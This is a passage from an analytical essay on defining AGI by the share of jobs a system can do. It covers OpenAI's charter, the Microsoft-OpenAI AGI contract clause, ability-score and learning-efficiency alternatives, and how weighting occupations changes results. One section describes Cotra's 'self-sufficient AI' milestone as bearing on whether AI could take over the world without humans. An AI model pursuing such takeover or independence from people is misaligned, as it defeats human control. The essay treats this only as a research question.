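The usual remedy is to require one system that learns the jobs. This requirement has a basis in research definitions, so it isn't just an ad hoc defense of partial thresholds. Fletcher and Khan reviewed these definitions and found a repeated emphasis on adaptation, learning and transfer, and much less interest in whether a system automates a narrow band of valuable tasks. One definition they discuss, from the AI researcher Pei Wang, equates intelligence with the capacity to "adapt to its environment while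 operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program built for a single job and unable to change would do badly by this standard, even if it did that job perfectly.

An examiner could check for learning by keeping some jobs secret. Suppose the examiner tells the developers which jobs make up 1,000 of the 1,500, lets them prepare for those however they like, and keeps the other 500 secret. The finished system then gets an apprenticeship in a random selection of the secret jobs. If it can do 95% of the jobs its developers prepared it for and learns 92% of the secret ones it tries, it is probably a general learner. If it learns only 10% of the secret ones, its developers have built a large collection of narrow skills, even if it is all in one program. A 90% threshold should therefore apply to the secret jobs. This would also make it harder for developers to tailor a system to the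 test, which another reader in the forum discussion thought they would do with any composite measure of AGI.

A modern AI agent may use a calculator, search the web and send parts of a task to copies of itself, much as a human worker relies on office equipment and colleagues. Using tools shouldn't disqualify it as a single system if it can find or make them without help. It should be disqualified if its developers have to add a new part for every new job, as with IBM's Watson.

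Some people have no reason to care whether one system does all the work. A bookkeeper replaced by a program is unemployed whether the program can only keep books or is a general learner. One reader in the forum discussion suggested that it may be interesting to ask separately when a single system will be able to do what humans can and when computer systems collectively will. The collective question may be better for predicting unemployment, but it is about automation, and calling the result AGI would ignore the meaning of "general".

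### OpenAI's charter and Mann's hiring test

OpenAI's charter uses one of the two best-known partial thresholds, "most economically valuable work", but sets no percentage. "Most" presumably means more than half, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that is more than half of jobs, hours or wages. It also doesn't require the systems to learn the work, or a single system to do all of it.

The charter is stricter in other respects. It requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which would exclude an assistant that can do nearly any office work but needs a person to check every step. It also requires them to outperform people. A system that only equaled human workers at every job would therefore fail the charter's definition, though it would meet many versions of the all-jobs threshold. A system that was slightly better than people at 60% of valuable work would meet the charter's definition even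 if it were useless at the rest. So a threshold that covers only most jobs isn't always easier to reach than one that covers all of them, because it may require better performance at each job.

People often soften this wording when they repeat it. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That version leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by matching humans rather than outperforming them. Both changes make AGI easier to reach, so a reader who knew only the paraphrase could think OpenAI had achieved its goal long before it met its charter's definition.

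Mann's economic Turing test sets the threshold at 50% of money-weighted jobs and uses a clearer standard: whether an employer would hire the agent after a trial. Over a few months, the employer would find out whether the agent forgets instructions, annoys clients or needs constant help, without anyone having to list everything the job involves in advance.

It has some weaknesses as a test for AGI, which Mann did not intend it to be. For example, it doesn't require the same agent to pass in every role, so a collection of specialized agents could reach 50%. Requiring a single system would fix this.

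The other weakness is that the employer isn't supposed to know the agent is a machine. An agent could hide this while working as a remote programmer but not as a roofer. If remote work accounted for only 40% of all pay, no agent could reach 50% under the original rules, however capable it was. Dropping this rule for in-person jobs would solve that problem, but some employers might then reject a good machine simply for being a machine.

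### What happened when money depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI's contracts contained a definition of AGI for almost seven years. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI said in its announcement that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

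The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This matches the charter's definition, except that it says "a system" instead of "systems". Read literally, the contract's definition excludes a collection of machines, although the lawyers may not have intended that.

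Willison points out that companies need something more concrete than the charter's wording if an agreement depends on when AGI has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have tried using a dollar figure. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on a 2023 agreement that the two companies had not disclosed. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agreement kept the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and added a financial one. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems also had to have "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

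The $100 billion figure comes from The Information's account of documents OpenAI gave investors. It doesn't appear in OpenAI and Microsoft's public statements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. People also tend to simplify it. Fletcher and Khan, for example, say ChatGPT must generate $100 billion in profits before anyone can declare AGI, but the reported wording requires only the ability to generate them. The difference could have mattered, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Under the reported wording, OpenAI could have argued that its systems had this ability years before it earned the profits, and Microsoft could have disagreed.

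Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, though it is easier to audit than job coverage. A company could make $100 billion from a product that does one thing extremely well, and a system that could do every job would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. METR groups the profit figure with a threshold of 10% growth in world GDP, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Both define AGI by its economic effects, which depend on customers, prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do.

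The companies then changed who would decide. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, which observers saw as a way for it to end or change Microsoft's rights. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the declaration too early. On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. A good deal depended on the panel:

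- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, a term that also appears in the copy of the statement published by Microsoft (2025).
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

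The agreement also made reaching AGI less of a sudden change for Microsoft, whose rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. But neither company's announcement included a definition for the panel to apply, and neither listed the jobs AGI must be able to do or the share of jobs required. In a joint statement the following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

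Two months later they removed the link. Under the amended agreement of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both give these terms in their statements, and neither statement mentions AGI. Willison took the wording about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026). At the September briefing where he welcomed the "AGI era", OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that no contractual trigger remained.

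Critics of partial thresholds could cite this history as evidence that a word like "most" is too vague when money is at stake. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a contractual threshold may reward delay and ambiguity even when the technology hasn't changed. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing incentives, since a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Others had their own reasons to interpret the definition generously, including Musk, who claimed in his case against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already reached a form of AGI.

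The history is much weaker evidence against a precise partial threshold, because the companies never announced one. In their statements, they don't mention any attempt to measure the share of jobs that OpenAI's systems could do, or any ruling by the panel. They also don't blame the definition for the change in April, which they said would give both sides more predictability and flexibility. An all-jobs threshold would have removed the argument over what "most" means, but the companies could still have argued over which jobs counted and how well a machine had to do them. A single occupation that machines couldn't do could also have kept OpenAI paying for decades. For this contract, the companies found it simpler to set end dates than to define AGI. The payments now end in 2030 at the latest and the license in 2032.

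## The case against counting jobs

Some researchers think the number of jobs a system can do is the wrong measure of AGI. They would rather judge a system by how it learns, which mental abilities it has, or whether it could keep itself running without people. Those who prefer to count jobs reply that most people will feel the effects of AI through work, and that it isn't clear whether any of the alternatives predicts what will happen to work.

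### How efficiently a system learns

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded to run his tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". It says the consensus definition is based on automating most economically valuable work, which it considers a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

Chollet formalized his own definition in 2019. His formula is long, but it works roughly like this:

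efficiency ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two systems become equally good at bookkeeping. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 90 units of practice and the other needs 9,990. If generalizing is equally hard for both, the first system learns 100 times as efficiently, because its knowledge and practice total 100 units and the other's total 10,000. An employer comparing their finished accounts might see no difference.

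A system could cover many jobs and still learn poorly. ARC Prize points out that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. A company with enough money could collect millions of worked examples for bookkeeping, then do the same for insurance claims, contract review and hundreds of other jobs. Each set of examples would increase the number of jobs the system could do without making it any better at learning the next one. If the tax rules changed, the company might have to collect new examples, while a human bookkeeper would read the new rules and apply them.

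*ARC Prize 2025*, a January 2026 technical report by ARC Prize's researchers, concluded that the reasoning of the best systems in 2025 still depended on how much relevant knowledge their training had covered. That finding may already be out of date. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC Prize's newest test, depending on the software around the model, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

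People who count jobs can accept nearly all of Chollet's argument and still care more about jobs. An insurance clerk whose employer replaces her with a system trained on ten million claims is out of work, however inefficiently the system learned. If developers can afford to train systems to do every existing job, inefficient learning may not slow automation much.

They can also ask whether efficiency on ARC Prize's tests predicts efficiency at work. The original puzzles show a few colored grids that change according to an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. A system might be very quick at this but slow to learn nursing. A good test would be to give systems with different scores the same apprenticeship in the same unfamiliar jobs and see whether the higher scorers learn faster.

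Counting jobs can also take learning into account. Most jobs change, so a trial that lasts long enough will include new software, clients and rules. A system that can't adapt without help from its developers will eventually do the job badly. The criticism that counting jobs ignores learning applies mainly to short tests on a published list of jobs.

### Scores for ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrow from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

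Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divide each ability into narrower ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn four points for working out a rule from examples, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 got seven of those ten points, losing two on working out rules and one on adapting to feedback.

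| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
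| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

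Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website on August 19, 2026, so the scores don't show what progress newer systems have made.

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that a system could have it and still score 90% overall, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises the stronger objection that averaging assumes strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would give GPT-5 zero.

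The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for 28% of the total and the other nine abilities for 8% each, GPT-5 would score about 46% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Aguilera Briones credits this kind of definition with using a well-tested theory and clearly specifying the human to compare machines with, but says researchers should disclose how they adapted and weighted the tests, because those choices don't come from the theory.

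The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework with a different list of ten abilities, the Japanese technology site @IT (2026) reports. It has separate categories for attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), but not for mathematics or reading. DeepMind proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults rather than with well-educated adults. People who score abilities therefore have to decide which abilities to include and which humans to use for comparison, much as people who count jobs do.

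Definitions based on ability tests also need a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which they say represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test. Many people with university degrees would presumably fall short. Their co-author Adam Khoja used a lower figure for his forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay with Laura Hiscott, and again in a later note. He gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95% with only half the points for long-term memory storage, so whether to excuse the last 5% is as much of a problem here as it is with jobs.

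The best reply from people who count jobs is that ability scores may not predict which jobs a system can do. People's scores on cognitive tests predict their job performance to some extent, partly because someone who does well on one test usually does well on others. Machines' abilities are much more uneven. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what their manager told them yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. If every job requires remembering yesterday's instructions, a system that scores 90% might be unable to do any job.

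An AI with poor long-term memory might still do many jobs by working around that weakness. Developers can give a model a very long text that includes its notes on everything it has done. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They expect this one to fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. An employer wouldn't mind the workaround if the work got done, and could check that with a trial of several months.

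Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", that it leaves out physical abilities, and that the score does not directly predict automation. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Job coverage is closer to what a labor ministry needs to know, but ability scores may help explain the failures that a count of jobs only records. For example, a low score for visual processing would suggest a narrower gap than a zero for memory storage.

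### Breadth and depth

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, measures generality and performance separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls them breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, and depth, how well it does each one. A chess program has great depth but almost no breadth, while a chatbot that gives mediocre answers about everything has great breadth but little depth. The five levels in *Levels of AGI* run from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and the three in between are based on percentiles of skilled adults: "Competent" means at least the median, "Expert" at least the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at least the 99th.

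This corrects a weakness in a single figure for job coverage, which depends heavily on how good the work has to be. Suppose a system matches the median worker in 80% of jobs but the 90th percentile in only 30%. Reporting only the 80% hides the difference between a system that could fill most jobs adequately and one that could replace the best people in them.

But people who count jobs can report both numbers. They can also point out that any measure of breadth depends on a choice of tasks. *Levels of AGI* refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks, and anyone applying it still has to choose which ones. A list of occupations has the advantage that AI researchers didn't draw it up to suit their systems.

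### Work that nobody pays for

A list of occupations also leaves out much of what people do. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue that nobody can define AGI without deciding what is worth doing. They say the word "intelligence" both describes and praises, so people who define it inevitably include their own values. Citing *Levels of AGI*, they say the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. They find similar values in Nilsson's employment test and in a test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months.

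A count of jobs leaves out unpaid work such as caring for family. A woman who looks after her neighbor's children for a wage is doing a job on the list, but looking after her own children isn't on it, although both take much the same patience and judgment. Weighting jobs by pay, as Benjamin Mann suggests, gives care even less weight, because a care worker on $35,000 a year then counts for a tenth as much as a surgeon on $350,000.

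People who count jobs can reply that they count paid work because people live on their wages, not because they think it is worth more than other activities. A machine that does a family's laundry saves them an afternoon, while one that does a laundry worker's job may leave her without an income. This is a good reason to count paid work when the question is about unemployment, but not when it is about general intelligence, because whether anyone pays for a task doesn't affect how much intelligence it takes.

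Leaving out unpaid work matters more when the threshold is most jobs than when it is every job. Most unpaid work has a paid equivalent, since there are professional cooks, cleaners, drivers, nannies and carers, so a system that could do every job could also do most housework and a lot of family care. But a system that could do 90% of jobs might be unable to do any of this work, if its paid equivalents were all in the other 10%. People who want a partial threshold could fix this by adding unpaid work to the reference list and weighting everything by hours instead of pay.

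The criticism also applies to ability tests. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors say Chollet takes for granted a range of tasks that fit human experience, and they criticize *Levels of AGI* for excluding physical tasks without explaining why. They accept value judgments but want people to make them openly and to involve more of the people AI will affect. Someone who counts jobs could be open about these judgments by publishing the list of jobs and the reasons for it.

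### An AI population that needs no people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks has become more watered down as it has become more popular. She told the careers organization 80,000 Hours about a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AIs that can do everything humans can do, then asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra didn't.

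In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a different milestone, which is a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to run and repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the robots that do all this. Later they would need new science to get around shortages of energy and materials. The milestone matters to Cotra's question of whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

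Cotra's milestone requires AIs to be in use as well as capable. If AIs could run power stations but people still ran them, the AIs might not survive without those people. Cotra sees this requirement as an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, so people who disagree with her disagree about the future rather than about the meaning of a word.

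Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, covers robot hands that can't match human touch, robots that break down too often, and knowledge that chip workers have never written down. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of a person's job while companies keep hiring people for the rest.

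Machines could put most office workers out of a job decades before they could mine quartz unaided, so a government that watched only for self-sufficiency would miss nearly everything that matters to workers. Cotra herself calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and says nobody should wait for it before taking precautions. She also wants to track how many people the AI population still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

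That number measures human labor, so Cotra hasn't entirely stopped counting jobs. In effect, she applies an all-jobs threshold to a much shorter list, containing only the work that keeps AI running. The list includes electricians and miners but not opera singers or marriage counselors. There is a reason to require every job on it, because a single missing one, such as replacing transformers, could eventually shut everything down. The list is short because Cotra is asking one specific question, and it wouldn't suit someone who wanted to know about general intelligence or unemployment.

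### Learning well and learning everything

Of these alternatives, Chollet's is the closest to the case for requiring every job. Nilsson wanted educable systems, and Chollet also cares about what a system can learn rather than what its developers have built into it. Neither would be satisfied with 1,500 separate programs for 1,500 jobs. Cotra's essay gives some reason to think learning also matters for work. In January 2026, she thought weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory helped explain why AI agents did worse on long, open-ended projects than on single tasks.

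ARC Prize's working test for AGI is also nearly as strict as an all-jobs threshold. ARC Prize (2025) says AGI will exist when researchers can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. If the test included physical work, a machine that couldn't learn to wash dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen would fail, because most people find that easy, but the same machine might still meet a 90% threshold.

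The two views differ on jobs that are hard for people. A machine that learned everything as efficiently as an ordinary person but could never become an opera singer would satisfy ARC Prize's definition and fail an all-jobs threshold.

The all-jobs threshold and Chollet's measure also treat practice differently. A system trained on millions of examples of every job would meet an all-jobs threshold that set no limit on training. It could still be a poor learner by Chollet's measure, which might become clear when it had to learn a new job. An apprenticeship with a limit on practice would narrow this difference, especially if the examiner recorded how much practice each job took as well as whether the system learned it.

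## How the way of counting changes the answer

Two people can agree on what share of jobs an AGI must be able to do, and on which tasks a system can perform, and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they count jobs differently. For example, "95 of every 100 jobs" could mean 95% of the occupations on a list, or the occupations that employ 95% of workers.

### Occupations, workers and wages

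Suppose an economy has ten occupations and 100 workers. Six occupations are office work and employ 30 people in total, each earning $100,000 a year. The other four are manual and employ 70 people, each earning $40,000. A system can do all the office work and none of the manual work.

| Way of counting | Office work | Whole economy | Share the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 6 | 10 | 60% |
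| Workers | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Wages | $3.0 million | $5.8 million | 52% |

If the threshold is "most jobs", the system passes easily when we count occupations, fails when we count workers, and barely passes when we count wages. If every manual worker got a $3,000 raise, the jobs the system can do would account for just under half of all wages, and it would fail by that measure too, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

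Published definitions differ in how they count jobs. Nilsson counted every job title on his list equally, Mann's test weights jobs by money, and OpenAI's charter doesn't specify a weight.

One advantage of the all-jobs threshold is that nobody has to choose how to weight occupations. A system that can do every occupation on a list can also do the work of everyone in those occupations, whatever they earn. The choice of weights begins to matter as soon as the threshold is even slightly below 100%.

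US figures show how much the way of counting can matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers about 830 occupations and 155.5 million jobs in May 2025. The three largest occupations are home health and personal care aides, retail salespeople, and fast-food and counter workers, with about 12.1 million jobs between them. One of the smallest is farm labor contractor, with 310. An unweighted count of occupations gives those 310 jobs the same weight as the 4.3 million held by home health and personal care aides.

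Suppose one system can do every occupation except the three largest. It covers 99.6% of occupations but only 92% of jobs. A second system can do everything except college teaching, which the bureau divides into 37 occupations, from forestry teacher to law teacher. It covers about 95.5% of occupations but 99% of jobs, because college teachers hold only 1.37 million jobs. With a threshold of 98%, only the first system is AGI if every occupation counts equally, and only the second is AGI if every job counts equally.

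A third way to compare the two groups is by total wages, the number of jobs multiplied by average pay, which come to about $142 billion a year for the college teachers and $125 billion for fast-food and counter workers. College teaching is 37 times as large as fast-food work by number of occupations, about a third as large by number of workers, and slightly larger by total wages. The fast-food wage total is probably too high, because the bureau calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, and many fast-food workers are part-time.

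Another weakness of counting occupations is that the result depends on how finely statisticians divide the work. If the bureau merged its 37 kinds of college teacher into one, a system that could do all 37 jobs and no others would go from covering 4.5% of occupations to about 0.1%, but the shares of workers and wages it covers wouldn't change. The official classification also groups its detailed occupations into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups, and "most" could mean something different at each level.

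The best argument for counting occupations equally is that AGI is supposed to be general. A system that could only care for people at home could fill more jobs than one that could do all 37 kinds of college teaching, but it would hardly be more general. But those 37 occupations draw on related abilities, so an unweighted list measures breadth poorly unless someone groups similar occupations first. Weighting by number of workers is better for predicting unemployment, and weighting by wages is better for predicting lost income tax.

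An occupation can also be too large a unit. About 1.9 million registered nurses work in general hospitals, 232,420 in doctors' offices and 198,180 in home health care. A system might be able to do the job in a doctor's office but not on a hospital ward. A count of positions would include the roughly 7% of nursing jobs that such a system could do, but a count of occupations would need a single yes or no for all of nursing.

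Even a detailed official list leaves out some workers. The bureau's survey excludes the self-employed, people who work for private households (such as a nanny paid by a family), the military and most of agriculture, so it counts only 6,500 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers. Anyone who uses these figures as a reference list will therefore exclude a good deal of work without having decided to.

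### Weights hidden in tests

Researchers may also apply weights unintentionally when they average test results. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 sets of tests for AI agents with the US labor market, weighting occupations first by employment and then by employment multiplied by salary. The tests were overwhelmingly about computer and mathematical work. Only 1.4% of the examples involved management, although Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work as digital.

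By the bureau's figures, management accounts for 7.2% of jobs and 14.9% of wages. Averaging a system's score over all these test examples would give management about a fifth of its weight by jobs and a tenth of its weight by wages, so a system could score very well and still be useless as a manager.

Wang and colleagues also put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment, more than twice the bureau's figure of 3.4%, or 5.3 million jobs. They used data from 2024, but one year's change can't explain a difference that large. They may have counted some workers more than once when they used shared codes to match their list of 1,016 occupations to the bureau's figures. This would happen if several occupations had the same code and each was assigned all the workers under it.

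### From tasks to whole jobs

Researchers often estimate the share of tasks a system can do, because tasks are easier to test than whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and a system has a 95% chance of being able to do each task, independently of the others. It can do about 95% of tasks, but only about 36% of jobs (0.95^20), because doing a job requires all 20 of its tasks. It would need to be able to do about 96.6% of tasks to do half of all jobs, and about 99.5% of tasks to do 90% of jobs.

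These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, meaning that failing at one task makes the system no more likely to fail at others in the same job. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of jobs, the system can do the other 95% from start to finish. If every job instead contains exactly one task the system can't do, it can't do any job completely. So a system that can do 95% of tasks might be able to do anywhere from 0% to 95% of jobs.

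Independence also can't hold for every way of dividing up the work. If someone split each of the same jobs into 200 small tasks and assumed an independent 95% chance of success on each task, the system could do only about one job in 28,500. But a bookkeeper's job doesn't become harder because someone describes it in more detail. When one task is split into ten, a system that could do the original can probably do most or all of the ten, so the chances must be related.

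*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that tasks aren't independent. It divides a job into steps that happen in a fixed order. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If an AI does the middle three steps in one go, the data scientist only has to check the report. If a person takes over the analysis, someone may have to check the AI's work both before and after that step. An employer might therefore give the analysis to the AI even if a person would do it better.

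To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of which tasks AI could help with, records of how people used Anthropic's AI models, and two sources for the order of the steps. One source was a set of business processes documented by people who carry them out, and the other was a language model's ordering of the tasks in each occupation, which they compared with sequences not produced by a language model. In both datasets, the steps done by AI came in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was also more likely to do the ones whose neighboring steps it did.

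Clustering of this kind could raise the share of jobs the system can do. Suppose it can still do 95% of tasks, but if it can do one task, its chance of being able to do the next is 98%. The chance that it can do all 20 is then 0.95 × 0.98^19, so it can do about 65% of jobs instead of 36%. The 98% is only an illustration, since Demirer and colleagues measured what people hand over to AI, and people may hand over a step because it saves a check. Their evidence casts doubt on independence for tasks people have given to AI, but it doesn't directly show that the tasks AI can't do are clustered too.

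Demirer and colleagues also found that, among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer steps when the suitable ones were scattered. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in each of two jobs. In the first job, the five come in a row, so a worker can check the result once. In the second, they alternate with steps that need a person, so the worker may have to check five times. The share is 50% in both jobs, but AI is much more useful in the first. They therefore say this share may be "a misleading predictor of occupational impacts".

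### When one task is missing

A count of whole jobs also needs a rule for jobs the system can almost do. In the original example with independent tasks, the system covers 36% of jobs if it must do all 20 tasks in a job, but about 74% if 19 are enough.

Anthropic's research includes a much looser cut-off, counting the jobs in which people used Claude, the company's AI model, for at least a quarter of the tasks. The share was 36% in data from January 2025 and rose to 49% when the company pooled its reports. These figures measure how widely Claude is used across occupations, not how many jobs it can do. Anthropic therefore also makes a calculation that accounts for how often Claude succeeds, how often workers do each task and how long the task takes.

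Time matters because some tasks in a job take much longer than others. A bookkeeper might spend six hours a day reconciling accounts and ten minutes explaining a problem to the owner, but a simple count of tasks would treat these as equal. In a separate study of the labor market, Anthropic weights tasks by time to calculate an average for each occupation, then weights occupations by employment. This is sensible for estimating how much working time AI might affect. However, a ten-minute task may still be one the business can't do without, and a weighted average might barely drop if AI couldn't do it.

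A task the system can't do saves a worker's job only if the employer can't move that task to someone else. Suppose 20 people each have 20 equally long tasks, and a system can do 19 of the tasks in every job. The share of jobs it can do completely is 0%. But if the employer can combine the 20 leftover tasks into one new job, it needs one worker instead of 20, so 95% of the positions could disappear.

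Jobs aren't quite so easy to rearrange. Dividing work among more people means more handovers, while giving one person a wider job may require someone with more skills, who costs more. Demirer and colleagues include both problems in their account of the long run, when firms can redraw the boundaries between jobs. AI can ease both, so their model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. A surgeon's missing ten minutes in the middle of an operation would be much harder to hand over than a bookkeeper's monthly meeting with the owner.

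Under the all-jobs threshold, a system fails if it can't do even one task that a job requires. A partial threshold could count either complete jobs or working hours, and the example with 20 workers shows that the two counts can give opposite answers. Counting complete jobs is closer to the usual meaning of "can do the job", but counting working hours probably gives a better idea of how many people an employer will need.

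### Farming and the date of the list

The share of work a system can do also depends on when someone lists the jobs. In England in 1600, roughly 65% of men worked in agriculture. Campop (2024), a group of population historians at Cambridge, puts agriculture's share of the labor force at 47% by 1701. The Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* reports a fairly steady fall in agriculture's share among adult men from 1601 to 1911 and beyond, except from about 1730 to 1801.

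Modern farm machines could do most of the work on a reference list made in 1600 and weighted by workers, but they can't do most of today's work. The share of "all work" that a machine can do can therefore shrink without the machine getting any worse. Machines don't fully explain the shift away from farm work, since agriculture's share had fallen below half well before anyone built a tractor.

ParrotRobot, a pseudonymous engineer writing on the forum LessWrong, used English farming to criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI as vague about what "most" work means (*ParrotRobot's Shortform*, 2025). ParrotRobot thought the most natural reading was that AI could do more than half of economically valuable work even after the economy had adjusted. Workers would then receive far less than half of GDP, while income from AI would make up more than half.

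Another user, robo, preferred to measure work by its value before the adjustment. They imagined someone in 1800 calling 2025 to find out how important mechanized farm equipment would become. If the caller asked what share of the modern economy goes to it, the answer would be tiny. The answer for top hats would be tiny too, so the caller might conclude that neither would matter much. robo was especially worried about a future in which AI can do remote work almost for free but human hands are still valuable.

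The ten-occupation economy shows why the two methods give different answers. Office work originally accounts for $3.0 million of the $5.8 million in wages, or 52%. Suppose the system now does all of it for a tenth of the price, $0.3 million, and the 30 office workers find manual jobs at $40,000 each. Total spending on work is then $4.3 million, of which the system receives about 7%. The system passes a 50% threshold only when its work is valued at the old prices, even though it does the same work in both calculations.

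ParrotRobot replied that people in robo's scenario wouldn't say AGI existed, because they would see that AI still couldn't do most of what people did. If progress were measured by today's work, ordinary software could also reach 50% gradually over fifty years without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

The second objection applies mainly to collections of separate programs, which a definition can exclude by requiring one system that learns. The first is a guess about how people will use the word, and it could be wrong if the change is fast. An accountant who lost her job last year and now stacks shelves would remember that most people in her city used to do office work.

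Measuring AI by its share of income also gives a cheap machine a lower score than an expensive one that does the same work. If the system did the office work for free, its share of income would be zero. ParrotRobot also describes the idea in terms of tasks, with AI doing more than half of them in a simple economic model. This avoids the problem with prices, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task and how much weight each task gets.

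robo's method is better for finding out how much existing work a machine could replace. ParrotRobot's is better for finding out whether people still do most of the work in the economy that follows. A worker choosing a career might want to know both, since her present job could disappear in an economy that still needs people for nearly everything else.

### Togelius's argument about new work

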